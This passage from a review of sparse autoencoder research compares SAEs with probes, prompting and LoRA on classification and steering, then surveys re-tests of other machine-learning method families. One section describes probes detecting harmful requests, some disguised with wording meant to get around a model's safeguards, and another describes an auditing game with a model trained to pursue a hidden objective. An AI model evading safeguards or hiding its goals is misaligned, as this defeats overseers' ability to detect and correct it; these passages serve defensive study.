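The latents from the random networks have simple meanings. One latent from an untrained network was active on the word "trainers" in texts about a tennis club, medical simulators and running shoes. Another, from a network with random weights, was active on the "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and a lighting company. A random network scrambles its input, but it scrambles the same token in a similar way each time, so an SAE can learn to recognize the token. A description such as "the word 'trainers'" is easy to write and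 check.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the trained networks from the random ones, which was how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models. Some latents from the trained model were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, a combination missing from the random models. An average interpretability score doesn't show this difference because a latent for one word counts as much as a latent for an idea.

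A random network does carry information about which token it is processing, so an SAE that finds this information is describing the network correctly, as Heap and colleagues point out. The result therefore doesn't show that SAEs find features that aren't there, though people sometimes take it that way. Heap and colleagues are criticizing the score, and they say they aren't claiming that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models.

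Other experiments had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues' interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. On chess, SAEs recovered far more of the board from a trained model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues respond that useful concepts in chess needn't be rare, whereas in text even a single word is sparse and meaningful. That seems a fair explanation of why random networks look so interpretable on text. It also supports using tests like the chess one, where recognizing the input tokens isn't enough to score well. So does SAEBench's comparison of Pythia-1B with a random copy, in which sparse probing separated the two networks much better than automated interpretation did.

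## Do the newer autoencoders beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

Benchmarks such as SAEBench mostly compare SAEs with one another. In early 2025, several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods on tasks that people might want to do for other reasons, such as classifying text or changing what a model writes about. If SAE latents match the features a network uses, they should make at least some of these tasks easier.

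### 113 classification tasks

The largest test, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), evaluated probing on a collection of 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions. The questions range from simple ones, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B and JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope.

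The team chose latents for its SAE probes as SAEBench does, but kept the top 16 or 128 and trained a logistic regression on them. It compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the activations themselves, including ordinary logistic regression (a linear probe), nearest neighbours and a small neural network. It scored each classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

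Trying many SAE probes and reporting the one that does best on the test data makes SAEs look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with what they called a "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they picked the method with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. For example, if an SAE probe scores 0.91 in validation and 0.88 on the test data, while logistic regression scores 0.90 and 0.89, including the SAE probe lowers the recorded score from 0.89 to 0.88.

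When data was plentiful and balanced, an SAE probe did best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers had expected no gain here, because an SAE loses some of the information in an activation. They hoped SAE probes would have an advantage in harder settings, where a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents might be less easily misled.

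| Setting | What the team changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, on 8 datasets | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

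The last two rows compare one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because validation data is unreliable when its labels are wrong or when it differs from the test data.

One failure on shifted data occurred because a latent was less general than its label, "mentions of living rooms", suggested. The latent, for the phrase "living room", had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations. In a test of the phrase in English and 15 other languages, it was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

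### How a better baseline removed most of the wins

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting harmful biology questions. Their SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token. When they tried the Anthropic approach on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

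The comparison was no longer fair, because the SAE probes could use the whole text while the ordinary probes used only one token. Anthropic had tried to correct for this by also taking the highest value of each activation coordinate across tokens. But the coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, and this pooling works poorly. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe that learns how much weight to give each token. When they added this probe to the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

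In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that several times a promising SAE result disappeared once they had worked hard enough on the baseline. This discouraged them because they "really wanted SAEs to win".

They also tested whether newer designs produced better probes than older ones, using eight types of SAE that the SAEBench team had trained on Gemma 2 2B, from the original ReLU design to Matryoshka. Reconstruction had improved over a year of new designs, but probing scores rose only slightly with release date. That trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the scatter between designs.

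A commenter on the post objected that even an ideal SAE might do worse in this comparison. All the tasks used the same layer, where the model may not represent the relevant concept as a single direction. Judging whether one sentence follows from another, for example, may also depend on hundreds of features. A linear probe can combine any number of weak signals, while an SAE probe is limited to 16 or 128 latents. The reply was that the results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for discovering features, but that SAEs are much less useful in practice if they capture the model's own concepts and not the ones people care about. The commenter seems right that doing worse at probing doesn't refute the assumptions behind SAEs, though it does remove one of the more obvious reasons to train one.

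### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a closer study of one safety task, using probes to detect whether a user is asking a chat model for help with something harmful. They trained the probes on harmful and harmless requests. Some harmful requests included extra wording meant to get around the model's safeguards, and some harmless ones contained alarming text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. To see whether the probes had learned to recognize harmful requests in general, the team tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with kinds of disguise that were not in the training data.

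A linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and more than 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 latents did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected a few meaningful latents to carry over better than a probe that could use every direction. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap, and how the team did that training made little difference.

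To test whether SAE probes lose because they can use only a few latents, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction, with no limit on the number of latents. These probes scored only 0.002 below probes on the original activations on familiar prompts, but 0.048 below on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had therefore discarded information that the probe needed to generalize.

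Smith and colleagues offered four possible explanations for the overall result, and guessed that several of them apply:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even for a perfect SAE.
- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form.
- Some of the relevant directions may be missing from the dictionary.
- Latents for misleading clues may be just as easy for a probe to use as latents for the real signal.

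The middle two would be faults of current SAEs that better training might fix, while the first might be a limit of the whole approach. In hindsight, the team was also unsure whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They still took the result as evidence against SAEs as a practical tool. This result and similar findings elsewhere led them to lower the priority of SAE research.

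SAEs did help in preparing the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the methods. The linear probe also benefited from the cleaning, so the final scores understate what the SAE contributed.

The study used only Gemma Scope SAEs and retrained versions of them, so it can't show whether another design would have done better.

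### Steering a model towards a concept

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes, so that it brings up a chosen concept. The usual way is to add a multiple of some direction d to the activation h:

h′ = h + αd

With an SAE, d is the decoder direction of the latent for that concept. Anthropic demonstrated this in 2024 with a chatbot that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, which made it one of the best-known uses of SAEs.

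Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with a dozen or so other methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took the concepts from the automatically written labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept was one that an SAE had supposedly learned. For steering, each model answered ordinary instructions, and a language model rated the answers 0, 1 or 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of these ratings:

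score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. Wu and colleagues also tested detection, where each method had to recognize texts containing the concept, with AUC as the score. These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Uses labelled examples | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
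| LoRA | Yes | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by training a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns one direction for both detecting a concept and steering the model. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

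The lowest score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most one in six SAE-steered answers scored above zero on all three ratings. Prompting means asking the model to include the concept. It benefits from companies training these models to follow instructions, but someone who just wants the model to mention baseball has no reason to care whether that makes the comparison unfair.

Wu and colleagues blamed the SAEs' poor results partly on the automatic labels, which tend to describe specific words and miss more abstract meanings. Their data support this for detection. When they used the training examples instead of the labels to find the best latent for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so the test was not demanding. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the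 best methods for detection but worse than SAEs at steering, so the direction that best detects a concept may not be good for producing it.

### Choosing latents by their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that the AxBench experiments used the wrong latents for steering. Some latents mainly respond to words in the input, and others mainly push the model towards certain words in its output. One latent in an early layer of Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary", and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in a later layer promoted words for hair, and amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few latents are strong in both roles, so researchers who choose latents by the text that activates them will often choose ones that steer badly.

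Arad and colleagues therefore gave each latent an output score. They amplified the latent once on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measured how much more likely the model became to produce the words that the latent's decoder direction favours. They then dropped latents with low scores and reran the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
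| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the figures in AxBench. Their SAEs already beat those figures before any filtering, so some other difference in the set-up must account for part of the gain. The filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filter also seems to make the task easier, because each AxBench concept comes from one latent, and dropping a latent appears to drop its concept. The scores for LoRA and prompting, by contrast, cover all 500 concepts. In a broader sample, a threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60% of latents.

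More recently, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defended SAEs in *Steering LLMs?* by replacing the labels on their latents. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched latents to tags by checking which latents were active in posts with each tag, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum that also passed a minimum output score. Steering with these latents worked about as well on several forums as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Removing the output score made little difference, so better matching accounts for most of the gain. SAEs with very few active latents steered no better than those with more.

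This shows that some latents cause what their labels describe, which is reassuring for anyone using SAEs to understand a model. It is weaker evidence that SAEs are a good steering tool. Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the best matches, while the LoRA score comes from a different set of concepts. Their method also needs labelled data, and avoiding this was one of the main attractions of SAEs. They call steering a form of "controlled damage" to the model, and that damage makes steering less useful in a real product.

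Picking the single best latent may be a mistake. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents with the highest statistical scores are often not the best for steering, and that other latents close to a linear probe's direction can work about as well. This fits with feature splitting, which can spread one concept over several latents.

SAEs have beaten baselines at a few narrow tasks. In one, Karvonen and others switched off latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in its code, which worked better than the alternatives when labelled data was scarce. Smith and colleagues consider such successes somewhat niche, since a regular expression is a simple concept that an SAE can probably capture easily.

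### Do interpretable latents steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE for interpretability with SAEBench's automated test and for steering with the AxBench procedure.

They measured the relationship with Kendall's rank correlation. Ignoring ties, this is the share of SAE pairs in which the SAE with more interpretable latents also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. The correlation was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

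Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next word. This at least roughly doubled the steering scores on all three models, and the average scores were 13% to 41% higher than when latents were selected by output score. But they kept whichever group of latents steered best for each SAE, which probably makes the method look better than it is. Among the selected latents, the correlation between steering scores and interpretability fell to 0.08 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

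One would expect a weak correlation, because steering depends on a latent's decoder direction and the automated interpretability score doesn't, as Chanin's shuffling test showed. A latent can therefore be easy to describe even if its decoder direction isn't useful for steering.

The study also gives the best evidence on whether the design of an SAE matters for steering. Averaged over the three language models, the scores were:

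| Design | All latents | Selected by output score | Selected by change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.155 | 0.233 | 0.346 |
| Gated | 0.124 | 0.278 | 0.280 |
| TopK | 0.169 | 0.256 | 0.309 |
| JumpReLU | 0.133 | 0.244 | 0.315 |
| BatchTopK | 0.163 | 0.289 | 0.444 |

BatchTopK did best once Wang and colleagues selected latents, though not on every model. The newer designs otherwise had no consistent advantage. Without selection, the original ReLU SAE steered better than the Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. It came second to BatchTopK in the last column. The choice of latents mattered more than the choice of design. Wang and colleagues did not include Matryoshka SAEs.

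### Discovering concepts nobody has named

Probing and steering both start from a concept that someone has already chosen. *Position* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that this explains the negative results. A person who wants to know whether a text mentions dogs can collect examples and train a probe, and a person who wants a model to talk about dogs can ask it to. Neither method helps someone who doesn't know which concept to look for. An SAE produces a long list of candidate concepts without anyone specifying one in advance, and a researcher can search the list for the ones that matter.

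Their main example is hypothesis generation. Given thousands of news headlines and the number of clicks each one received, the task is to work out what makes people click. Movva's method, which *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) also describes, has three steps:

1. An SAE turns the embedding of each headline (a vector that represents the whole text) into a short list of active latents.
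2. A statistical method such as the Lasso selects the latents that best predict clicks.
3. A language model compares headlines that activate a selected latent with headlines that don't, and describes the difference. The description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks.

This work compared the SAE method with baselines, including asking a language model for hypotheses directly, topic models, counts of short word sequences, and the same procedure without the SAE. According to Peng and colleagues, the SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than these, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Movva led that study and co-led the position paper, so this is not an independent assessment, but SAEs had failed this kind of comparison in probing and steering.

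A flawed latent also does less harm when generating hypotheses than in a probe. Once a researcher has the hypothesis that protests attract clicks, they can test it without the SAE by having people or a language model label the headlines. This check catches false hypotheses, but not hypotheses the researcher missed because the dictionary has no latent for the concept.

Social scientists have started to use the approach. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* adapts the selection step so researchers can control for other variables they specify. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) keeps latents whether or not they predict an outcome, then tests the resulting long list with statistical methods designed for many hypotheses at once.

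Success at this task is weak evidence that SAEs find a network's features. The aim is to learn about headlines and readers, so a latent only has to pick out a pattern in the text that people can recognize. SAEs could be excellent for analysing text even if all three assumptions about networks were wrong.

Peng and colleagues also give examples of what happens inside a model. In one, researchers at Anthropic used a method closely related to SAEs, which predicts the output of later layers, to study how a language model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found that a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. The model had apparently planned its rhyme, and experiments that changed the latents supported this. Researchers would have had difficulty guessing in advance that they should probe for "rabbit".

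The distinction between known and unknown concepts is useful, but the evidence fits it less neatly than Peng and colleagues suggest. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs for discovery, looking for faults in their datasets. One latent appeared to detect ungrammatical sentences, and its activations often conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. When the team had three language models vote on the sentences, the result differed from 25% of the labels. Another latent revealed that AI-written texts in a different dataset usually ended with a full stop, while human-written ones tended to end with a space. The team then found that they could also identify both problems by looking at the text that most strongly activated an ordinary logistic regression probe.

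Kantamneni and Engels still thought SAEs had an advantage at this kind of work. Existing tools made the latents much quicker to inspect, and a probe gives only one direction, so it could miss a fault that was the second or third most important clue. Nobody had measured this advantage. Kantamneni and Engels suggested a benchmark in which people have to do a lot of this work in a short time.

### Comparing and auditing models

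The same approach can show how two language models differ. Researchers run an SAE on both models' answers and look for latents that are active more often for one of them. They could compare a model before and after fine-tuning in the same way. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison of two sizes of the open model OLMo 2, which found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Movva and others applied SAEs to data on which answers people prefer, and found that raters often favoured toxic answers. Peng and colleagues report no baselines for these cases, so it is unclear whether a language model asked to read both sets of answers would have found the same patterns.

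Auditing is the use of SAEs with the most obvious value for safety. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other groups try to find it without knowing what it is. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with four teams and a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams identified the objective, using methods that included SAEs, attempts to provoke the behaviour, and searches through the training data. The game tests discovery more realistically than probing does, because the teams could not have collected labelled examples of a flaw they had not yet found. But because the teams used several methods, the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. Smith and colleagues listed auditing and hypothesis generation among the "signs of life" for SAEs, in the same report that described SAEs' failure to detect harmful requests.

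None of this work on discovery helps a researcher choose between designs. Peng and colleagues treat SAEs and their close relatives as one family and expect the best design to keep changing. These studies didn't test whether a Matryoshka SAE would lead to different audit results or hypotheses than a TopK one. It might well, since a latent with gaps could hide the cases an investigator needs to see.

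## What happened when other crowded families of methods were re-tested?

In several other areas of machine learning, researchers published many variants of one method and reported nearly every one as an improvement. Others later compared the variants under equal conditions. Most of the reported gains shrank and some disappeared, but a few held up.

These re-tests have much the same design. A team gives a set of published methods the same data, network and amount of tuning, and adds an old, simple method tuned just as carefully. It then trains each method several times from different random seeds and compares the average results on test data that wasn't used for any earlier choice.

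Equal tuning matters because a method's best score tends to rise with the number of settings tried, even if the method is no better. Suppose two equally good methods have scores that follow the same bell curve across settings. On average, the best of 5 settings will be 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 will be 2.5 above it. A researcher who tries 100 settings for a new method and 5 for the baseline will therefore tend to find a gain of 1.3 standard deviations, even though the new method is no better.

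### Baselines that nobody had tuned

Metric learning, which is useful for image search, trains a network to turn images into vectors so that pictures of the same kind of thing end up close together. The contrastive loss, from 2006, pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. Papers on newer losses often reported more than twice its accuracy.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, tested 13 losses from 2006 to 2019. Every loss got the same pretrained network and 50 rounds of automated tuning, using only the training classes. The team then trained each one ten times with its best settings. The scores below are the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class:

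| | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network only | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive loss (2006) | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet loss (2006) | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| Best newer loss | 67.7 | 85.5 | 76.2 |

On images of birds, the contrastive loss beat every newer loss. On images of cars and products, the best newer losses, CosFace and ArcFace, were 3 to 4 points ahead of it, which is well outside the margin of error but far less than a doubling. Both came from face recognition, and metric learning papers had consistently left them out of their comparisons.

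The low scores for the old losses seem to come partly from a 2016 paper. Its code used half as many pairs as there were images in a batch, so a batch of 32 used 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Most later papers copied the scores instead of running the old losses themselves. Some also changed the network. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 while competing methods had used GoogleNet, and ResNet50 was 7.6 points better on birds before any metric learning.

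LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the fine-tuning method that steered better than SAEs in AxBench, has a similar history. It leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product adds a correction:

h = Wx + BAx

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 had used a fixed learning rate (the size of each training step). They then tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and nine variants. One variant, PiSSA, starts A and B from the strongest directions in W instead of from random numbers and zeros. These are its scores and LoRA's on math problems with the model Gemma-3-1B, at one batch size:

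| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |
| Best for each method | 20.5% | 20.7% |

A researcher who tried only the first rate would find PiSSA 3 points better, while one who tried only 0.0011 would find it 4 points worse. At their best rates, the two methods differ by less than the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues also found that PiSSA needs a lower rate because the loss curves about ten times as sharply at its starting point as at LoRA's, which they measured in another model.

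On that model, all ten methods finished within 0.84 percentage points of one another, and the gaps elsewhere were about 2 points at most. The variant DoRA still beat LoRA by up to 1.1 points when the thin matrices were very thin. Lee and colleagues also point to LoRA-One, which they didn't test, but for which a gain of about 2% had been reported after a proper search over learning rates. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) similarly found, from more than 3,000 experiments on 20 variants, that LoRA with proper settings matched or beat most of them.

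Re-tests of optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates, confirmed more of the claimed gain. AdamW has long been the standard for training language models, and papers on rival optimizers claimed they were 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many of these papers had compared against AdamW with a badly chosen learning rate. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, as large a speedup as most of the rivals had claimed.

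Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten rival optimizers, adjusting one setting at a time until no further change helped. They measured speedup as the amount of data AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the rival needs. No speedup exceeded 1.4, and at 1.2 billion parameters the highest was only 1.1, which saves 9% of the data.

The best rivals, including Muon and Soap, multiply the gradient by a matrix instead of scaling each weight separately. They were consistently about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models of up to 520 million parameters, so these methods were a real improvement at that scale. The original Soap paper was one of the few whose researchers had tuned AdamW separately, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

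Careful re-tests can still disagree. At about the same time, a study by Semenov and others ranked two AdamW-like optimizers above Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is mostly because Semenov's team used much smaller batches in its most heavily tuned experiments, which favours optimizers that average out noise.

### Lucky runs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce images and another to tell them apart from real ones. By 2017 there were many versions, and papers often reported the best score they had obtained. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared seven of them. They tried 100 random settings for each GAN on each of four image collections, then retrained the best one 50 times from different seeds. Their main score, FID, measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. These are four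 of the seven:

| | Digits | Clothing | Small photos | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any GAN variant consistently beat the original. This seems to slightly understate WGAN's results, since it did at least as well as the original on all four datasets and clearly better on clothing and faces. But WGAN was also more sensitive to its settings. When the team used one dataset to narrow the range of settings and searched only that range on the others, the original GAN held up better.

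LSGAN's average of 87.1 on small photos has a standard deviation of 47.5, so a single run is almost no evidence of how good it is there. A weaker GAN could also beat a stronger one if researchers tried more settings for it, so Lucic and colleagues recommended reporting the spread of results for a fixed tuning budget, not just the best result.

They used one modest network architecture and warned that harder images and larger networks might reveal bigger differences. Later designs did differ. *StudioGAN* (2022), a shared benchmark of 30 GANs, reports that StyleGAN2 tends to produce more varied but lower-quality images than BigGAN.

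Luck can matter just as much in network pruning, which removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020), Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues pruned more than 800 networks with a few simple methods. In one case, a method's accuracy was 0.88 with one random seed and 0.61 with another. The results also depended on the starting network. Two methods were about equally accurate on one trained copy of a network, but one of them was more accurate at high compression on another copy.

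### Rivals from the same family

Blalock and colleagues mostly studied published work. They collected 81 papers on pruning but could not determine which method was best. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one. The papers used 195 combinations of dataset and network, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers. Some researchers had unknowingly reinvented methods from the 1980s.

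Some variants may still have been better than others, but nobody could tell. Pruning itself clearly works. Many papers had shown that it can shrink a network a lot with little or no loss of accuracy, and when researchers remove many weights, many methods do better than removing them at random. But Blalock and colleagues also found that switching to a better architecture generally helps more than pruning, which researchers couldn't learn by comparing pruning methods only with each other.

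Recommender systems, which suggest things like films or articles to users, show what happens when the methods in a family are compared mainly with one another. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural methods from leading conferences in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* and could reproduce the results of 7. Simple methods, such as recommending items similar to those a user already likes, often beat 6 of those 7.

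The comparison was somewhat uneven because the team retuned the simple methods but kept the published settings for the neural ones. They argued that this was fair because they used the same data and code as the original papers. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a longer study with more baselines, reported that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

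Two of the neural methods, CDL from 2015 and CVAE from 2018, show how progress within a family can mislead. Both recommend scientific articles, and CVAE always did better than CDL. The scores below are the share of relevant articles that appear among the top 50 recommendations, on one of the datasets:

| Method | Articles found |
|---|---|
| CDL (2015) | 5.4% |
| CVAE (2018) | 7.7% |
| Simple similarity method | 18.4% |

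CVAE improves on CDL, but someone choosing a recommender for short lists on this dataset should use neither. CVAE did win on some of the other datasets when the list had 100 or more items. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues noticed that researchers often claimed progress by beating another neural method that was a weak baseline.

They also found misuse of test data. The code for two methods used test scores to decide when to stop training. A third method, SpectralCF, beat every simple method by a wide margin on the data split its researchers published. That split's test set contained far more ratings of popular items than a random split would. On random splits, SpectralCF was no better than recommending the most popular items to everyone.

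The exception was Mult-VAE, which beat the simplest methods by 10% to 20% and, on some measures, beat a well-tuned linear method by up to 5%. On the measure the team had tuned for, the difference nearly disappeared, and the linear method was sometimes slightly ahead. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues therefore called this progress only partial.

### Recovering hidden factors without labels

The closest parallel to SAE research is the study of disentangled representations. Researchers in that field assume that a few independent factors, such as an object's shape, size and position, generate each image. They try to train a network to represent each factor with its own latent, without labels for the factors. Most methods modify a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a few noisy latents and rebuilds the image from them. The variants add penalties meant to keep the latents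 independent.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, began by proving that this is impossible without further assumptions. A simple case shows why. Let size and brightness be two independent factors, s and b, that each follow the same bell curve. Now define two new factors:

u = (s + b)/√2,  v = (s − b)/√2

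Like s and b, u and v are independent and follow the same bell curve. Exactly the same images could come from a world where the true factors are s and b or from one where they are u and v. A method that uses only images can't distinguish the two worlds, so it must get the factors wrong in at least one of them. Locatello and colleagues proved that a similar substitution exists for any set of independent factors with a smooth enough distribution, not just bell curves.

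The theorem covers any way of turning factors into images, however complicated. SAEs assume something much narrower, which is that features combine by addition and few are present at once. This rules out the substitution above, because mixing sparse features makes them less sparse. An input with s = 1 and b = 0 has one active feature, but in terms of u and v it has two, each at 0.71. So the theorem doesn't show that SAEs must fail. It does mean that their success depends on assumptions about the network, which better training can't make true. (Whether those assumptions are enough to single out one dictionary is a separate question.)

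Real images might also have structure that makes the factors recoverable, so Locatello and colleagues tested six VAE variants on seven collections of images with known factors. They trained 12,600 models, running each variant on each collection with six penalty strengths and 50 seeds per strength. No variant was consistently best. On average, the choice of variant explained 37% of the variation in scores, the variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the other 41%.

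Strengthening the penalty mostly worked as intended on the noisy latents used in training, making them less correlated. But researchers normally use the noise-free averages of these latents as the representation, and for most variants those averages became more correlated.

The team also found no reliable way to pick a good model without labels. Reconstruction error and other label-free scores didn't consistently identify one. The team then took the variant and penalty strength that had scored best in one test and reused them in another. With the same data and metric but a new seed, this did at least as well as a random choice 81% of the time. When both the data and the metric changed, the figure fell to 55%, only slightly better than chance.

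Finally, Locatello and colleagues tested whether disentangled representations make it easier to learn a new task from few examples, which was one of the main reasons for wanting them. They found no reliable benefit, but were cautious about this result because their models hadn't reliably separated the factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one metric but not by another.

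### How SAE research compares

Weak baselines have distorted SAE results as well. In SAEBench's early results, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer designs, but this reversed after the team retrained them with a better recipe. More than half of the SAE probes' wins in Kantamneni and colleagues' study disappeared once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

Differences between random seeds also make SAE designs hard to compare. In Chanin's audit, the seed affected one SAEBench score far more than the SAE's settings did, but those settings differed less than the VAE variants that Locatello and colleagues compared. The SAEBench team trained only about one SAE for each combination of design, model, width and target L0. SAE research therefore still lacks a comparison like the one for metric learning, in which every design is tuned separately and run ten times.

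SAE researchers were quicker to compare methods under the same settings. SAEBench compared the main designs of 2024 on the same data within about a year, whereas metric learning researchers were still comparing results from different networks more than a decade after the contrastive loss appeared.

There is also less sign of tuning on test data. The nearest equivalent is selecting latents or probes using the same scores that a paper later reports. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this, but Wang and colleagues did not.

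The neural recommenders are the closest match to SAEs in practical results. Newer SAEs reconstruct activations better than ReLU SAEs, just as CVAE beat CDL, but linear probes and prompting usually beat the whole SAE family at classification and steering. A paper that compares its SAE design only with other SAEs can't show this.

The SAE variants' gains held up better than those of most methods in these re-tests, at least on the kind of measure that the original papers had used. Many of the metric learning and LoRA gains vanished, but in SAEBench most of the newer SAE designs kept their lead in reconstruction at a low L0, and Matryoshka SAEs kept theirs in absorption. Musgrave and colleagues pointed out that a theory of why a new loss works is worthless if the loss doesn't work. That criticism doesn't apply to the work on shrinkage, which researchers measured directly and then removed.

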